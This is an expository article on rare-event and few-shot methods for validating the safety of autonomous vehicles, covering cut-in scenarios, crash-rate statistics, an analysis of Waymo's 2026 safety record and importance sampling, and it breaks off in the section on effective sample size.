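# Rare-event and few-shot methods for validating the safety of autonomous driving systems

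## Driving systems, scenarios and the three questions a safety test can ask

An automated driving system combines sensors and software to drive a vehicle without human help. Validating such a system means collecting evidence that it is safe enough for the roads it will use. A competent system crashes so rarely that a tester who only watches it drive will see almost no crashes. Rare-event methods focus testing on dangerous situations and then estimate how often those situations would arise in ordinary traffic. Few-shot methods work with only a few tests or recorded incidents by drawing on knowledge from other sources.

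Regulators now have to judge evidence of this kind. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulation for fully automated driving. According to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the system must drive at least as well as a competent human, and manufacturers must support their case with simulation, track tests and trials on real roads. The fleets are still small but growing fast. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* cites an estimate of 8,000 private robotaxis in China and the United States in 2025, more than double the 2024 figure.

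### What a driving system does and where people test it

Most driving systems repeat four jobs many times a second. Perception turns camera, radar and laser scanner readings into a list of nearby objects with their positions and speeds. Prediction estimates where those objects will be over the next few seconds. Planning chooses a path and a speed, and control converts that choice into steering, throttle and brake commands. Some developers train one neural network to do several of these jobs together. In either design, errors in an early job affect the later ones. If perception fails to detect a cyclist for half a second, a planner that works correctly may still route the car through the space the cyclist occupies.

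Manufacturers promise only that a vehicle should work normally within its *operational design domain*, a set of roads, conditions and technical limits. A taxi service confined to the dry streets of one city has a different domain from a system for driving lorries on motorways, so the crash rate of one is a poor guide to that of the other.

In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues rank three test settings by how much the tester controls: public roads, closed courses and simulators. On public roads, the traffic is real, but the tester can't script it. On a closed course, the tester can make the surrounding vehicles follow set rules. A simulator gives the most control and is the only setting where a tester can stage thousands of collisions without hurting anyone. Its drawback is that everything in it, including the other drivers, is a model.

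### Scenarios and the cut-in

A *scenario* is a short driving situation that a tester can write down as a list of numbers describing positions, speeds and the behaviour of other road users. The list is usually written $x$. The running example here is the *cut-in*, in which another car moves from a neighbouring lane into the space ahead of the system under test. *Few-Shot Scenario Testing for Autonomous Vehicles Based on Neighborhood Coverage and Similarity* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a cut-in with two numbers, the gap between the cars at the moment of the lane change (the range, $R$) and the rate at which that gap changes (the range rate, $\dot R$). If neither car reacts, a 20-metre gap that shrinks by 5 metres a second closes in 4 seconds, which is called the *time to collision*.

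The variable $x$ stands for the inputs to a simulation run that are random or chosen by the tester. In cut-in studies, it often specifies only the starting conditions, and the simulation determines what follows. In studies of longer drives, it includes every random influence throughout the run.

The *natural distribution*, written $p(x)$, models how often each scenario occurs in ordinary driving. Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016), in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios*, built one from a field study in Ann Arbor, Michigan, in which instrumented cars recorded 403,581 lane changes ahead of them. The researchers kept only the 173,692 lane changes (about 43 per cent) in which the gap was closing. To generate an artificial cut-in, their model first draws the lane-changing car's speed from the recorded speeds. It then draws the inverse of the gap and the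 inverse of the time to collision from two smooth curves fitted to the data, and uses these values to calculate the speed of the car behind. They used inverses so that short gaps and short times, which are dangerous and unusual, would lie in the tail of each curve.

The natural distribution is therefore an estimate like any other. Its tail, where the crashes are, rests on the fewest recordings.

### A formula in place of a car

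Many studies of testing methods never touch a real driving system. They test the *Intelligent Driver Model*, a formula for how a car follows the one in front. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, devised it to reproduce traffic jams on German motorways. With the settings they used, the acceleration of the following car is

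$$\dot v = a\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^{4}-\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^{2}\right],\qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

Here $v$ is the car's speed, $v_0$ the driver's desired speed, $s$ the actual gap and $s^*$ the desired gap. The first two terms in the bracket make the car accelerate on an empty road, but less strongly as it nears $v_0$. The last term produces braking that grows steeply when the actual gap falls below the desired one. The desired gap consists of a standstill distance $s_0$, a time headway $T$ multiplied by the speed, and an allowance for the closing speed $\Delta v$ (the range rate with its sign reversed). The constants $a$ and $b$ are the maximum acceleration and a comfortable deceleration.

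Suppose that in the cut-in above, the following car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) when the other car enters 20 metres ahead, and the gap is closing at 5 metres per second. Treiber and colleagues used a desired speed of 120 km/h, a headway of 1.6 seconds, $a = 0.73$ and $b = 1.67$ metres per second squared. With these values and an assumed $s_0$ of 2 metres, the desired gap is about 118 metres, nearly six times the actual gap, and the formula gives a deceleration of about 25 metres per second squared. No ordinary car can brake that hard, since an emergency stop on dry tarmac reaches perhaps 8 to 10. Such hard braking is also unnecessary, because a steady deceleration of about 0.6 would avoid a collision if the car ahead held its speed.

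Treiber and colleagues describe their model as collision-free, and braking of this strength helps explain why. Crashes can occur when a study limits braking to what tyres allow, adds errors to the sensor readings, or counts any gap below a threshold as a crash. Li, Yang and colleagues use such a threshold, and the version of the model they tested crashed in about 3 of every 10,000 cut-ins. At that rate, a commuter who met five cut-ins a day would crash about every two years.

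Researchers test the formula because it takes little compute to run. They can run it through every scenario in a small problem, learn its true crash rate, and check whether a testing method recovers that rate from far fewer runs. This is a fair test of the method, but it is not evidence about a commercial driving system, which has to find the other car with a camera before it can measure the gap.

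### Simulators and black boxes

A simulator connects the system under test to a model of its surroundings and moves both forward in small time steps. In *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018), the system receives an observation at each step and acts on it. The surroundings then change in response to that action and to a *disturbance*, the paper's term for anything random, such as a gust of wind, a pedestrian's change of pace or another driver's swerve. A complete run is one path through these steps. With dozens of steps and many possible disturbances at each, there are far too many paths to check one by one.

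In *black-box testing*, the tester feeds inputs to the system and observes the outputs, without using any knowledge of how the system works inside. The alternative is to reason from the design. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) explain in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* that formal verification, which analyses a mathematical model of the system, can prove that no failure exists but struggles with large problems. It is generally impractical for a neural network with millions of parameters. Black-box testing works on almost any system that runs, but it cannot provide that proof, because a system that has passed a thousand tests may still fail the next one. Passed tests only raise confidence.

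How much confidence a passed test provides depends on whether a system that handles a hard case will also handle an easier one, an assumption testers seldom state. When Li, Sifakis and colleagues tested eight openly available driving systems, most were not this consistent. Passing a tight cut-in is therefore weak evidence that a system will handle one with more room.

### Failure and its probability

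A *failure* is the event the test looks for, usually a collision that involves the system under test. Once a tester has fixed what counts, the *failure probability* is

$$\mu = \mathbb{E}_p[\mathbf{1}(\text{failure})]$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}(\text{failure})$ equals 1 if the run fails and 0 if it does not. The expectation $\mathbb{E}_p$ is the long-run average over runs drawn from the natural distribution $p$. Because an average of ones and zeros is the share of ones, $\mu$ is the share of runs that would fail if the system met situations as often as they occur in ordinary traffic.

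If the same scenario can end with or without a crash, each scenario contributes its own chance of a crash, weighted by how common it is. Suppose that of every million cut-ins, 999,000 are gentle and never lead to a crash, 990 are tight and lead to a crash 1 per cent of the time, and 10 are very tight and lead to a crash half the time. The expected number of crashes is 9.9 plus 5, or 14.9 per million, so $\mu$ is about $1.5 \times 10^{-5}$. If the records were misleading and 20 in a million are actually very tight, $\mu$ rises by a third even though the car hasn't changed. A failure probability therefore depends on both the system and the natural distribution.

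The number just worked out is per cut-in, so converting it to crashes per mile requires knowing how many cut-ins occur per mile. Zhao and colleagues modelled only cut-ins with a closing gap, so their starting point is a probability per closing cut-in. If the other lane changes are harmless, the probability per lane change is 43 per cent of that.

### Three questions

Corso and colleagues divide safety validation into three tasks, each meant to answer a different question. Much confusion about test results comes from people answering one of these questions and reporting the result as an answer to another.

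The first question is whether the system can fail at all. Searching for any run that ends in failure is called *falsification*. A single failing run answers the question, and a developer can learn a lot from it. But the answer is almost always yes, so it is nearly worthless for judging safety. Lee and colleagues give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the vehicle's lane too late for any driver to avoid it. Li, Sifakis and colleagues object that many published test methods create impossible situations like this and then fail the system for crashing. Zhao and colleagues make the related complaint that worst-case testing ignores how probable the worst case is, so it may be an unfair way to compare two designs.

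The second question is which failing run is most probable under the natural distribution, meaning the $x$ that maximises $p(x)$ among all runs that fail. This run is called the *most likely failure*, and adaptive stress testing is a family of methods for finding it. The freak swerve is not the most likely failure if a more probable run also ends in a crash.

The third question is how probable failure is overall, and the answer is $\mu$. Corso and colleagues single out this task as important for acceptance and certification. A list of failures is not enough for that purpose, because "at least as well as a competent human" is partly a claim about how often things go wrong, and a list doesn't give a rate.

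The second answer can leave us far from the third, because the most likely failure may account for only a small share of the total risk. For example, a system might have one failing path with probability $10^{-8}$ and ten thousand others with probability $10^{-9}$ each. The first path is ten times likelier than any other, but the others have a combined probability of $10{,}000 \times 10^{-9} = 10^{-5}$, a thousand times higher. An engineer who finds the most likely failure and repairs it perfectly would remove only about 0.1% of the risk.

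Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, say that the most likely failure "provides a bound on the likelihood of failures", since every other failure is at most as likely. This bounds the probability of each individual failure, but it bounds their total probability only if we know how many failures there are, which we don't in a black-box test. In the toy case, the total probability of failure is 1,001 times that of the most likely failure.

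When the variables are continuous, as gaps and speeds are, any exact value has probability zero, and $p(x)$ is a density, a probability per unit of $x$. The peak of a density can move when the same scenarios are described by a different variable. For the same car in the same traffic, the "most likely" crash could therefore differ between a study that describes cut-ins by their range and one that uses the inverse of the range, as Zhao and colleagues do. The failure probability would be the same in both.

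*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) argues that answering the third question can also answer the other two, because a method that maps where the failures lie will find examples along the way and can pick the likeliest from the map. This is an advantage over falsification, which tends to settle on a single failure and leave the rest unexplored, as *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes. But it depends on having the map. In the toy case, a tester who just draws runs from the natural distribution and counts crashes would wait about 100,000 runs for the first one, and the chance that it was the most likely failure would be 1 in 1,001. Importance sampling is meant to shorten that wait by drawing dangerous runs more often and correcting the count afterwards.

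### Two meanings of "few-shot"

In machine learning, *few-shot learning* means learning a task from a handful of examples by relying on knowledge gained elsewhere. A program that has already learned to compare thousands of kinds of object may need only three photographs to recognise a new kind, which would be far too few for a program that started from nothing. Because the program relies mostly on this earlier knowledge, how well it performs depends on how closely the old task matches the new one.

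In driving safety, "few-shot" covers two different problems. One is a shortage of tests. A government laboratory may have the time and money to put a car through only ten cut-ins, yet still need to estimate its crash rate. Li, Yang and colleagues named this problem *few-shot testing* and compared it to few-shot learning. The laboratory supplements its few tests with knowledge from surrogate models, which stand in for the car and can be simulated as often as needed before the real tests begin.

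The other problem is a shortage of incidents. Researchers may want to train a model, for example to recognise danger or generate realistic crashes for a simulator, but have records of only a few crashes. The knowledge from elsewhere might come from the huge stock of uneventful driving or from near misses. A laboratory can choose its ten cut-ins to be as informative as possible, but nobody chooses which crashes end up in the records, so ten recorded crashes may all be rear-end collisions at traffic lights.

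## Why dangerous failures are rare in driving data

Crashes killed 32,719 people on American roads in 2013, but Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, so the rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. In *Driving to Safety*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) also give rates of 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. On average, that is one reported crash about every 526,000 miles and one death about every 92 million miles.

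Serious crashes are rare partly because they usually require several things to go wrong at once. Suppose that one cut-in in 1,000 is tight, one in 20 happens on a wet road, and the perception system loses track of the other car for half a second in one in 10,000. If a crash requires all three and they are independent, it happens once in 200 million cut-ins. But they probably aren't independent, because rain also interferes with sensors. If perception lapses are ten times more likely on wet roads than overall, the crash happens once in 20 million cut-ins. Multiplying the separate rates can therefore make a system look much safer than it is.

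The other reason is that every improvement to the system removes some of the failures. Crashes are common in an immature system. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware Universe, an openly available driving system, and measured $3.01 \times 10^{-3}$ crashes per mile, or one every 332 miles. They put this at about 1,000 times the human rate. A developer can learn a lot from a system that crashes that often, but as the common faults are fixed, the remaining ones take more and more driving to find.

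### Long tails, class imbalance and unknown hazards

Engineers often call this the "long-tail problem". Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, argue that people use the phrase loosely and that the shape of the distribution doesn't matter. A distribution has a long tail when many unusual kinds of event together make up a substantial share of the total. If there were 1,000 kinds of strange object and a car met each kind once in a million miles, it would meet one of them every 1,000 miles on average, so strange objects as a group would not be rare. A system with a single kind of failure that occurs once in 100 million miles has no long tail, yet its tester would still have to drive it 100 million miles on average to see it fail. Testing is hard because dangerous events are rare in total, and Liu and Feng add that these events are scattered among a vast number of variables,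 such as weather, road layout and the behaviour of other people.

*Class imbalance*, in which a training set contains far more examples of one category than of another, is a milder version of this problem in machine learning. The usual remedies include showing the program the rare examples more often. Liu and Feng write that such remedies usually cope with ratios below about 1,000 to 1, whereas the ratio in safety-critical perception often exceeds a million to 1. They cite Kalra and Paddock for the larger figure, but that study counts crashes per mile, not images, so the figure is best read as an order of magnitude. A million examples would include about 1,000 rare ones at the first ratio but only about one at the second, and the program would learn about only that one incident however often it saw the example.

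Tight cut-ins may be rare, but a tester who has a model of cut-ins can generate as many as needed. A simulator, however, will never produce a hazard that nobody has put into the natural distribution, no matter how many runs the tester does. Liu and colleagues found several unsafe scenarios for Autoware that they had not known about beforehand. Real roads contain hazards that nobody has thought of, which is a good reason to value real miles even when simulated ones are far cheaper.

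### What a clean record proves

Suppose a car has driven $n$ miles without a failure. How high could its true failure rate still be? Let $p$ be the chance of a failure in any one mile, and assume that it stays the same throughout and that the miles are independent. The chance of $n$ clean miles is then $(1-p)^n$. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of $p$ at which such a clean record would occur only 5 per cent of the time:

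$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because $\ln(1-p)$ is almost exactly $-p$ when $p$ is small, and $-\ln 0.05$ is 2.996. To show that a car's death rate is no higher than the human rate of $1.09 \times 10^{-8}$ per mile, a tester therefore needs $2.996 / (1.09 \times 10^{-8})$, or about 275 million, miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock reported this figure and calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

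This limit means that a car exactly as safe as human drivers would complete 275 million clean miles only 5 per cent of the time. It does not mean that a car with such a record has a 95 per cent chance of being at least as safe as human drivers.

The test is also hard to pass. A car twice as safe as human drivers would have only a 22 per cent chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, and one ten times as safe would still fail about one time in four. If one death occurs, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles by the same reasoning.

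### The cost of counting failures directly

A clean record gives only an upper limit. To estimate the failure rate itself, a tester has to see some failures. The simplest method is *crude Monte Carlo*, which means drawing $n$ runs from the natural distribution and counting the share that fail. Each run scores 1 or 0, with a variance of $p(1-p)$, so the standard error of the share is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. A confidence interval extends $z$ standard errors to either side of the estimate, where $z$ is 1.645 for 90 per cent confidence and 1.96 for 95 per cent. Dividing that distance by $p$ gives the *relative half-width*, $e$, which measures precision as a fraction of the estimate:

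$$e = z\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{z^2(1-p)}{p\,e^2}$$

For a failure probability of $1.58 \times 10^{-7}$ per run, a relative half-width of 0.3 and 90 per cent confidence, the formula gives $2.706 / (1.58 \times 10^{-7} \times 0.09)$, or about $1.9 \times 10^8$ runs. At one second per run, a single processor would need six years.

Those 190 million runs would contain only about 30 failures, and the precision of the estimate depends entirely on that number. When $p$ is small, the number of failures required is $(z/e)^2$, however rare they are. Rarity only determines how many runs it takes to see each one. Kalra and Paddock use the same formula with miles in place of runs and $1-p$ rounded to 1. For a relative half-width of 20 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, they need 96 events. At Autoware's crash rate, 96 crashes would take about 32,000 miles, while 96 deaths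 at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles.

Showing that a car is safer than human drivers can take even longer, because the tester has to detect a difference between two small rates. Kalra and Paddock calculate that if the car's true death rate were 20 per cent below the human rate, it would take about 5 billion miles to have a 50 per cent chance of detecting the difference, and 11 billion to have an 80 per cent chance. Detecting a 5 per cent improvement would take 215 billion miles. The distances they calculate for more common outcomes are much shorter.

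| What the miles must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, given no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% below the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

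Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe through test driving alone before selling them. In 2016, no developer they knew of had as many as 100 autonomous vehicles. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, now drives more than 4 million miles a week. At that rate, it would pass 275 million miles in about 16 months, but 8.8 billion would take 42 years.

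### Three serious crashes in 271 million miles

Waymo (2026) reported in June that its cars had driven more than 220 million miles without a human driver by the end of March. They had 47 fewer crashes causing a serious or fatal injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, a reduction of 94 per cent. On 24 September, Waymo announced that it had extended the record on its safety hub, a public web page, to the end of June 2026. The record now covers 271.3 million miles and shows 55 fewer such crashes, a reduction of 95 per cent.

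These percentages are based on a small number of crashes. The unrounded reduction of 94.82 per cent and the difference of 55 crashes are consistent only with about 58 crashes expected from human drivers and three from Waymo. The March figures also imply three Waymo crashes, as do those in the earlier edition of Waymo's hub, which gave a 92 per cent reduction over 170.7 million miles to December 2025.

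The reduction therefore rose from 92 to 95 per cent because the fleet drove another 100 million miles without adding a serious crash to the count. That isn't evidence that the cars became safer in 2026, since at their earlier rate there was about a one-in-six chance of no serious crash over that distance. The count may also rise later, because Waymo takes the severity of these injuries from police reports and marks a crash "unknown" if it cannot get the report in time. One more serious crash would lower the reduction to 93 per cent, and three more to 90 per cent.

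For three serious crashes, the exact Poisson method, which is standard for small counts, gives a 95 per cent interval of 0.62 to 8.77 for the expected number. That is 0.002 to 0.032 serious crashes per million miles, a 14-fold range. Compared with the 58 expected from human drivers, the reduction is between 85 and 99 per cent.

Waymo uses the same exact method for the intervals it plots around its crash rates, so those should match. For the percentage reduction, it uses a related method that also allows for chance variation in the human crash count. This makes little difference because the human benchmark covers many more miles. In Waymo's example using airbag crashes, the interval barely changes once the benchmark exceeds 100 million miles.

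The same data look much more uneven when divided by city. The expected numbers and probabilities below are calculated from the mileages, rates and percentages on Waymo's hub.

| City or area | Driverless miles (millions) | Serious crashes expected at the human rate | Serious crashes counted | Chance of so few at the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 33 | 2 | below 1 in a billion |
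| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 10 | 0 | about 1 in 20,000 |
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 9.5 | 1 | about 1 in 1,300 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 3.6 | 0 | about 1 in 35 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 1.9 | 0 | about 1 in 7 |

Waymo lists a 100 per cent reduction for Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. That is strong evidence in Los Angeles, but in Atlanta a fleet no safer than human drivers would get the same result one time in seven.

Less severe crashes allow a more precise estimate. Waymo's figures imply 183 crashes with any reported injury, against about 1,024 expected from the human benchmark. If that benchmark is right, the interval for the reduction is 79 to 85 per cent.

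These crashes also show that safer driving changes the mix of failures left to study. Waymo's rate of injury crashes between vehicles at intersections was 96 per cent below the human rate, but its rate of front-to-rear injury crashes was only 48 per cent below. As a result, front-to-rear crashes make up almost half of Waymo's total, compared with about a sixth at human rates. A model trained on Waymo's crashes would have 88 front-to-rear collisions to learn from and only 15 at intersections.

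### The dispute over the human benchmark

Waymo counted its own crashes, but it had to estimate how many crashes human drivers would have had. Most objections to its results concern that estimate. The estimate would have to be more than six times too high for serious injuries, and nearly five times too high for all injuries, before the interval included the possibility that Waymo's fleet is no safer than human drivers.

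The oldest difficulty is defining a crash. A federal order requires Waymo to report even minor crashes, while records of crashes by human drivers come mostly from the police. The federal road safety agency, NHTSA, estimates that about 60 per cent of human drivers' crashes with only property damage, and 32 per cent of those with injuries, are never reported to the police. Waymo raises its human benchmark for injury crashes to account for this, but concedes that a national correction may not suit every city. Without the correction, the estimated reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent instead of 82. Waymo makes no correction for serious injuries, which probably favours the human drivers.

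Minor crashes can no longer be compared with those of human drivers. NHTSA relaxed the reporting rules in June 2025, so operators no longer have to report some injury-free crashes with less than $1,000 of damage. In response, Waymo (2025) dropped its comparison of all crashes because no human benchmark has the same threshold.

Absolute crash rates depend heavily on definitions, but the ratio between Waymo's rate and the human rate may not. Auto Service World, a trade publication, describes a study that found 0.28 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 1.49 for human drivers. Waymo's own figures are 0.67 and 3.77. The study's rates are less than half as high, but it found that Waymo's rate was 81 per cent lower than the human rate, almost the same reduction as in Waymo's figures. This would be expected if each analysis treats Waymo and human drivers alike.

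A crash rate depends on whether it counts crashes or crashed vehicles. Police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles in the United States in 2022, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Waymo counts each of its vehicles that crashes, so its rate should be compared with the second figure. Comparing it with the first would make the fleet look almost twice as bad as it is. Kalra and Paddock's benchmark of 190 crashes per 100 million miles also counts crashes rather than vehicles, so it is too strict a standard for a fleet.

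Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its vehicle, even if the vehicle may have contributed. It does this because police records omit untouched vehicles too. This keeps the comparison consistent, but if a robotaxi brakes suddenly and two other cars collide while avoiding it, neither Waymo's data nor the police data includes the robotaxi's part in the crash.

The human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers and old cars, so another objection is that the average driver is too easy to beat. Kalra and Paddock report that alcohol was a factor in 41 per cent of fatal crashes. If the same share held for serious injuries, removing those crashes from the benchmark but keeping all the miles that drunk people drove would lower the expected number from 58 to 34. Waymo's three would still be 91 per cent fewer.

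Waymo replies that it compares itself with existing traffic because it wants to measure its effect on current road safety. It uses a model of a sober, attentive driver in other research, but it cannot turn that model into a crash rate because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive.

*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes an analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Property-damage claims were 88 per cent lower than for human drivers overall, and bodily-injury claims were 92 per cent lower. Compared with people driving recent cars, the reductions were 86 and 90 per cent, so newer cars explain little of the difference. Waymo took part in the research, however. The paper also cites a comparison by Chen and Shladover of driverless cars in San Francisco with Uber drivers,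 whose work is more similar to that of the driverless cars than most people's driving is.

Crash rates also depend on where and when cars drive. Waymo weights its benchmark towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, but it cannot adjust for time of day because human mileage records are annual averages. Human crash rates are higher late at night, so the benchmark could be too high or too low, depending on when the taxis are busy.

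According to Quartz (2026), analysts have also pointed out that Waymo's cars use only urban roads mapped in advance, and critics want more independent evaluation because so much of the data comes from the company. Waymo answers that its papers have passed peer review and that anyone can download its data and repeat the calculations. However, the crash reports themselves still come from Waymo.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types among driverless and human crashes, which doesn't require mileage but cannot show whether crashes became rarer. Kalra and Paddock pointed out that human driving changes too, a problem that no method removes. American traffic deaths fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so a car that is safer than today's drivers may not be safer than those of the next decade.

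### Deaths, new cities and new software

The record is fairly strong evidence that, on the surface streets of these five areas taken together, Waymo's fleet had far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. No plausible error in the benchmark would reverse that result, but it doesn't show whether the fleet causes fewer deaths. Waymo publishes no separate comparison for deaths because it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. At the 2013 national rate, human driving would have led to about three deaths over 271 million miles, so even a fleet with none would fall just short of Kalra and Paddock's bound. Waymo instead cites a study in which it simulated fatal human crashes from Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. The strength of this evidence depends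 on how realistic the simulation was.

Waymo's safety record does not automatically apply to new places. The company opened its service to everyone in Dallas and Houston in August 2026 and is preparing to launch in Denver, London and Munich. The comparison with human drivers on its safety hub excludes freeways, and none of the five areas it covers gets much snow. Humans have 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, so Waymo would need to drive about 14 million miles in a new city without one to meet the zero-failure bound. By the end of June, it had driven 8.6 million miles in Atlanta.

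New software is harder to judge, because the 271 million miles combine every version Waymo has used on the road without a driver. The company says that dividing them by version would leave too little data in each group, and that researchers pool data in the same way when they study other safety technologies. Pooling is reasonable for judging the programme as a whole, but it is little help in judging a new update. At its past rate, the fleet has a serious crash about once every 23 weeks. If an update doubled that rate, Waymo would need roughly four years at its present mileage to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change with 95 per cent confidence.

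Crashes in which an airbag deploys happen about once a week, so a doubling in their rate would be detectable in about two months. Near misses are even more common. Either could give an early warning if its rate rises and falls with that of serious crashes. Waymo therefore tests each new version against acceptance criteria before release, rather than waiting for road data before approving it, and uses the road record afterwards to check whether that process worked.

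## Importance sampling: testing where failures are likelier and correcting for it

Importance sampling draws runs from a *proposal* $q(x)$, a distribution in which dangerous scenarios are more common than in traffic. Failures are therefore also more common than in traffic, so the tester weights each one to correct for the difference.

### The estimator

The weight is the *likelihood ratio*, $p(x)/q(x)$. If the proposal generates a scenario 1,000 times as often as traffic does, a failure in that scenario counts as one-thousandth of a failure. After $n$ runs, the estimate of the failure probability is the average of the weighted failures:

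$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}(\text{failure}_i)\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)},\qquad x_i \sim q$$

This estimate is *unbiased*, which means that its average over many repetitions of the whole experiment equals the true value. The proposal generates scenario $x$ with probability $q(x)$, and a failure there adds $p(x)/q(x)$. On average the scenario contributes the product of the two, in which $q(x)$ cancels:

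$$\mathbb{E}_q[\hat\mu] = \sum_x q(x)\,\mathbf{1}(\text{failure})\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)} = \sum_x p(x)\,\mathbf{1}(\text{failure}) = \mu$$

In the earlier example, tight cut-ins end in a crash 1 per cent of the time and very tight ones half the time, and the overall failure probability is $1.49 \times 10^{-5}$. The table shows what a tester should expect from 1,000 runs with a proposal that generates mostly tight and very tight cut-ins.

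| Cut-in | Share in traffic | Share in proposal | Weight | Expected crashes | Weighted crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 99.9% | 20% | 4.995 | 0 | 0 |
| Tight | 0.099% | 40% | 0.002475 | 4 | 0.0099 |
| Very tight | 0.001% | 40% | 0.000025 | 200 | 0.0050 |

The weighted crashes add up to 0.0149, and dividing by 1,000 runs gives $1.49 \times 10^{-5}$, as it should. Crude Monte Carlo would most likely have produced no crashes in 1,000 runs. But the four crashes in tight cut-ins account for two-thirds of the estimate, so with two or six of them instead, the estimate would have been a third lower or higher.

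The cancellation works only if $q(x)$ is above zero wherever a failure can occur in traffic. The proposal may leave out harmless scenarios, but a failing scenario that it can never generate is missing from the sum. A proposal that generates such a scenario once in a billion runs meets the condition but is just as bad in practice, because nobody will run the test long enough to benefit.

### The ideal proposal

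The number of runs depends on how much the weighted results vary. For a relative half-width $e$, and with $z$ set by the confidence level as before, Zhao and colleagues give

$$n = \frac{z^2}{e^2}\left(\frac{\mathbb{E}_q[\mathbf{1}(\text{failure})\,w(x)^2]}{\mu^2}-1\right),\qquad w(x)=\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

Setting $q = p$ makes every weight 1 and gives back the crude Monte Carlo formula. At the other extreme, the bracket falls to zero if every run fails and every failure has the weight $\mu$. The proposal that achieves this is

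$$q^*(x) = \frac{\mathbf{1}(\text{failure})\,p(x)}{\mu}$$

which is the failure distribution. A single run from it would give the exact answer. Unfortunately, its formula contains $\mu$, the number that the tester is trying to find, and using it would also require knowing in advance which scenarios fail. Practical methods look for a proposal that resembles the failure distribution and has a formula that the tester can evaluate.

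Even a rough resemblance saves a huge number of runs. Suppose the failure probability is $10^{-6}$ and the tester wants a relative half-width of 30 per cent at 90 per cent confidence, so that $z^2/e^2$ is about 30. Crude Monte Carlo takes about $3.0 \times 10^7$ runs. Now suppose one run in ten fails under the proposal and every failure has the weight $10^{-5}$. The average is still $0.1 \times 10^{-5} = 10^{-6}$. The expectation in the formula is $0.1 \times 10^{-10}$, which is ten times $\mu^2$, so the bracket equals 9 and the tester needs about 270 runs. The tester still has to see about 27 failures, compared with about 30 in the crude test, but failures occur 100,000 times as often under the proposal.

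### A failure mode that the proposal misses

The saving depends on the weight being constant, which means that the proposal makes every kind of failure more common by the same factor. A system can have several *failure modes*, or separate groups of scenarios in which it fails. Suppose the total of $10^{-6}$ is split equally between crashes after a tight cut-in and crashes into a lorry stopped beyond a bend, each with probability $5 \times 10^{-7}$. The tester knows about cut-ins and builds a proposal in which one run in ten ends in a cut-in crash, with weight $5 \times 10^{-6}$. The same proposal produces a stopped-lorry crash once in a billion runs.

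After 270 runs, the tester has seen about 27 cut-in crashes and almost certainly no lorry crash. The estimate is $5 \times 10^{-7}$, half the true value, with a 90 per cent interval from about $3.5 \times 10^{-7}$ to $6.5 \times 10^{-7}$. More testing makes this worse, because 27,000 runs would narrow the interval to plus or minus 3 per cent around the same wrong estimate.

The estimator is still unbiased. A lorry crash has the weight $5 \times 10^{-7} / 10^{-9} = 500$, so if one occurred in the 270 runs, the estimate would jump to about 1.85, which is impossible for a probability. This happens in about one experiment in 4 million, just often enough to bring the long-run average up to $10^{-6}$. With the true weights, the formula gives about 7.5 billion runs for a reliable estimate, 250 times as many as crude Monte Carlo needs. But the tester has to estimate the expectation in that formula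 from the 270 runs, which contain no weight of 500, and so concludes that 270 runs are enough.

Overestimates and underestimates are therefore not equally likely. Because the estimate can't be negative and equals the true probability on average, it can be ten or more times too high in at most one experiment in ten, but there is no such limit on how often it can be far too low. A tester who finds 27 weighted cut-in crashes has good evidence that the failure probability is at least about $5 \times 10^{-7}$, but much weaker evidence that it is no higher.

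### Effective sample size

Testers often check the weights by calculating the *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted failures that would give about the same precision:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

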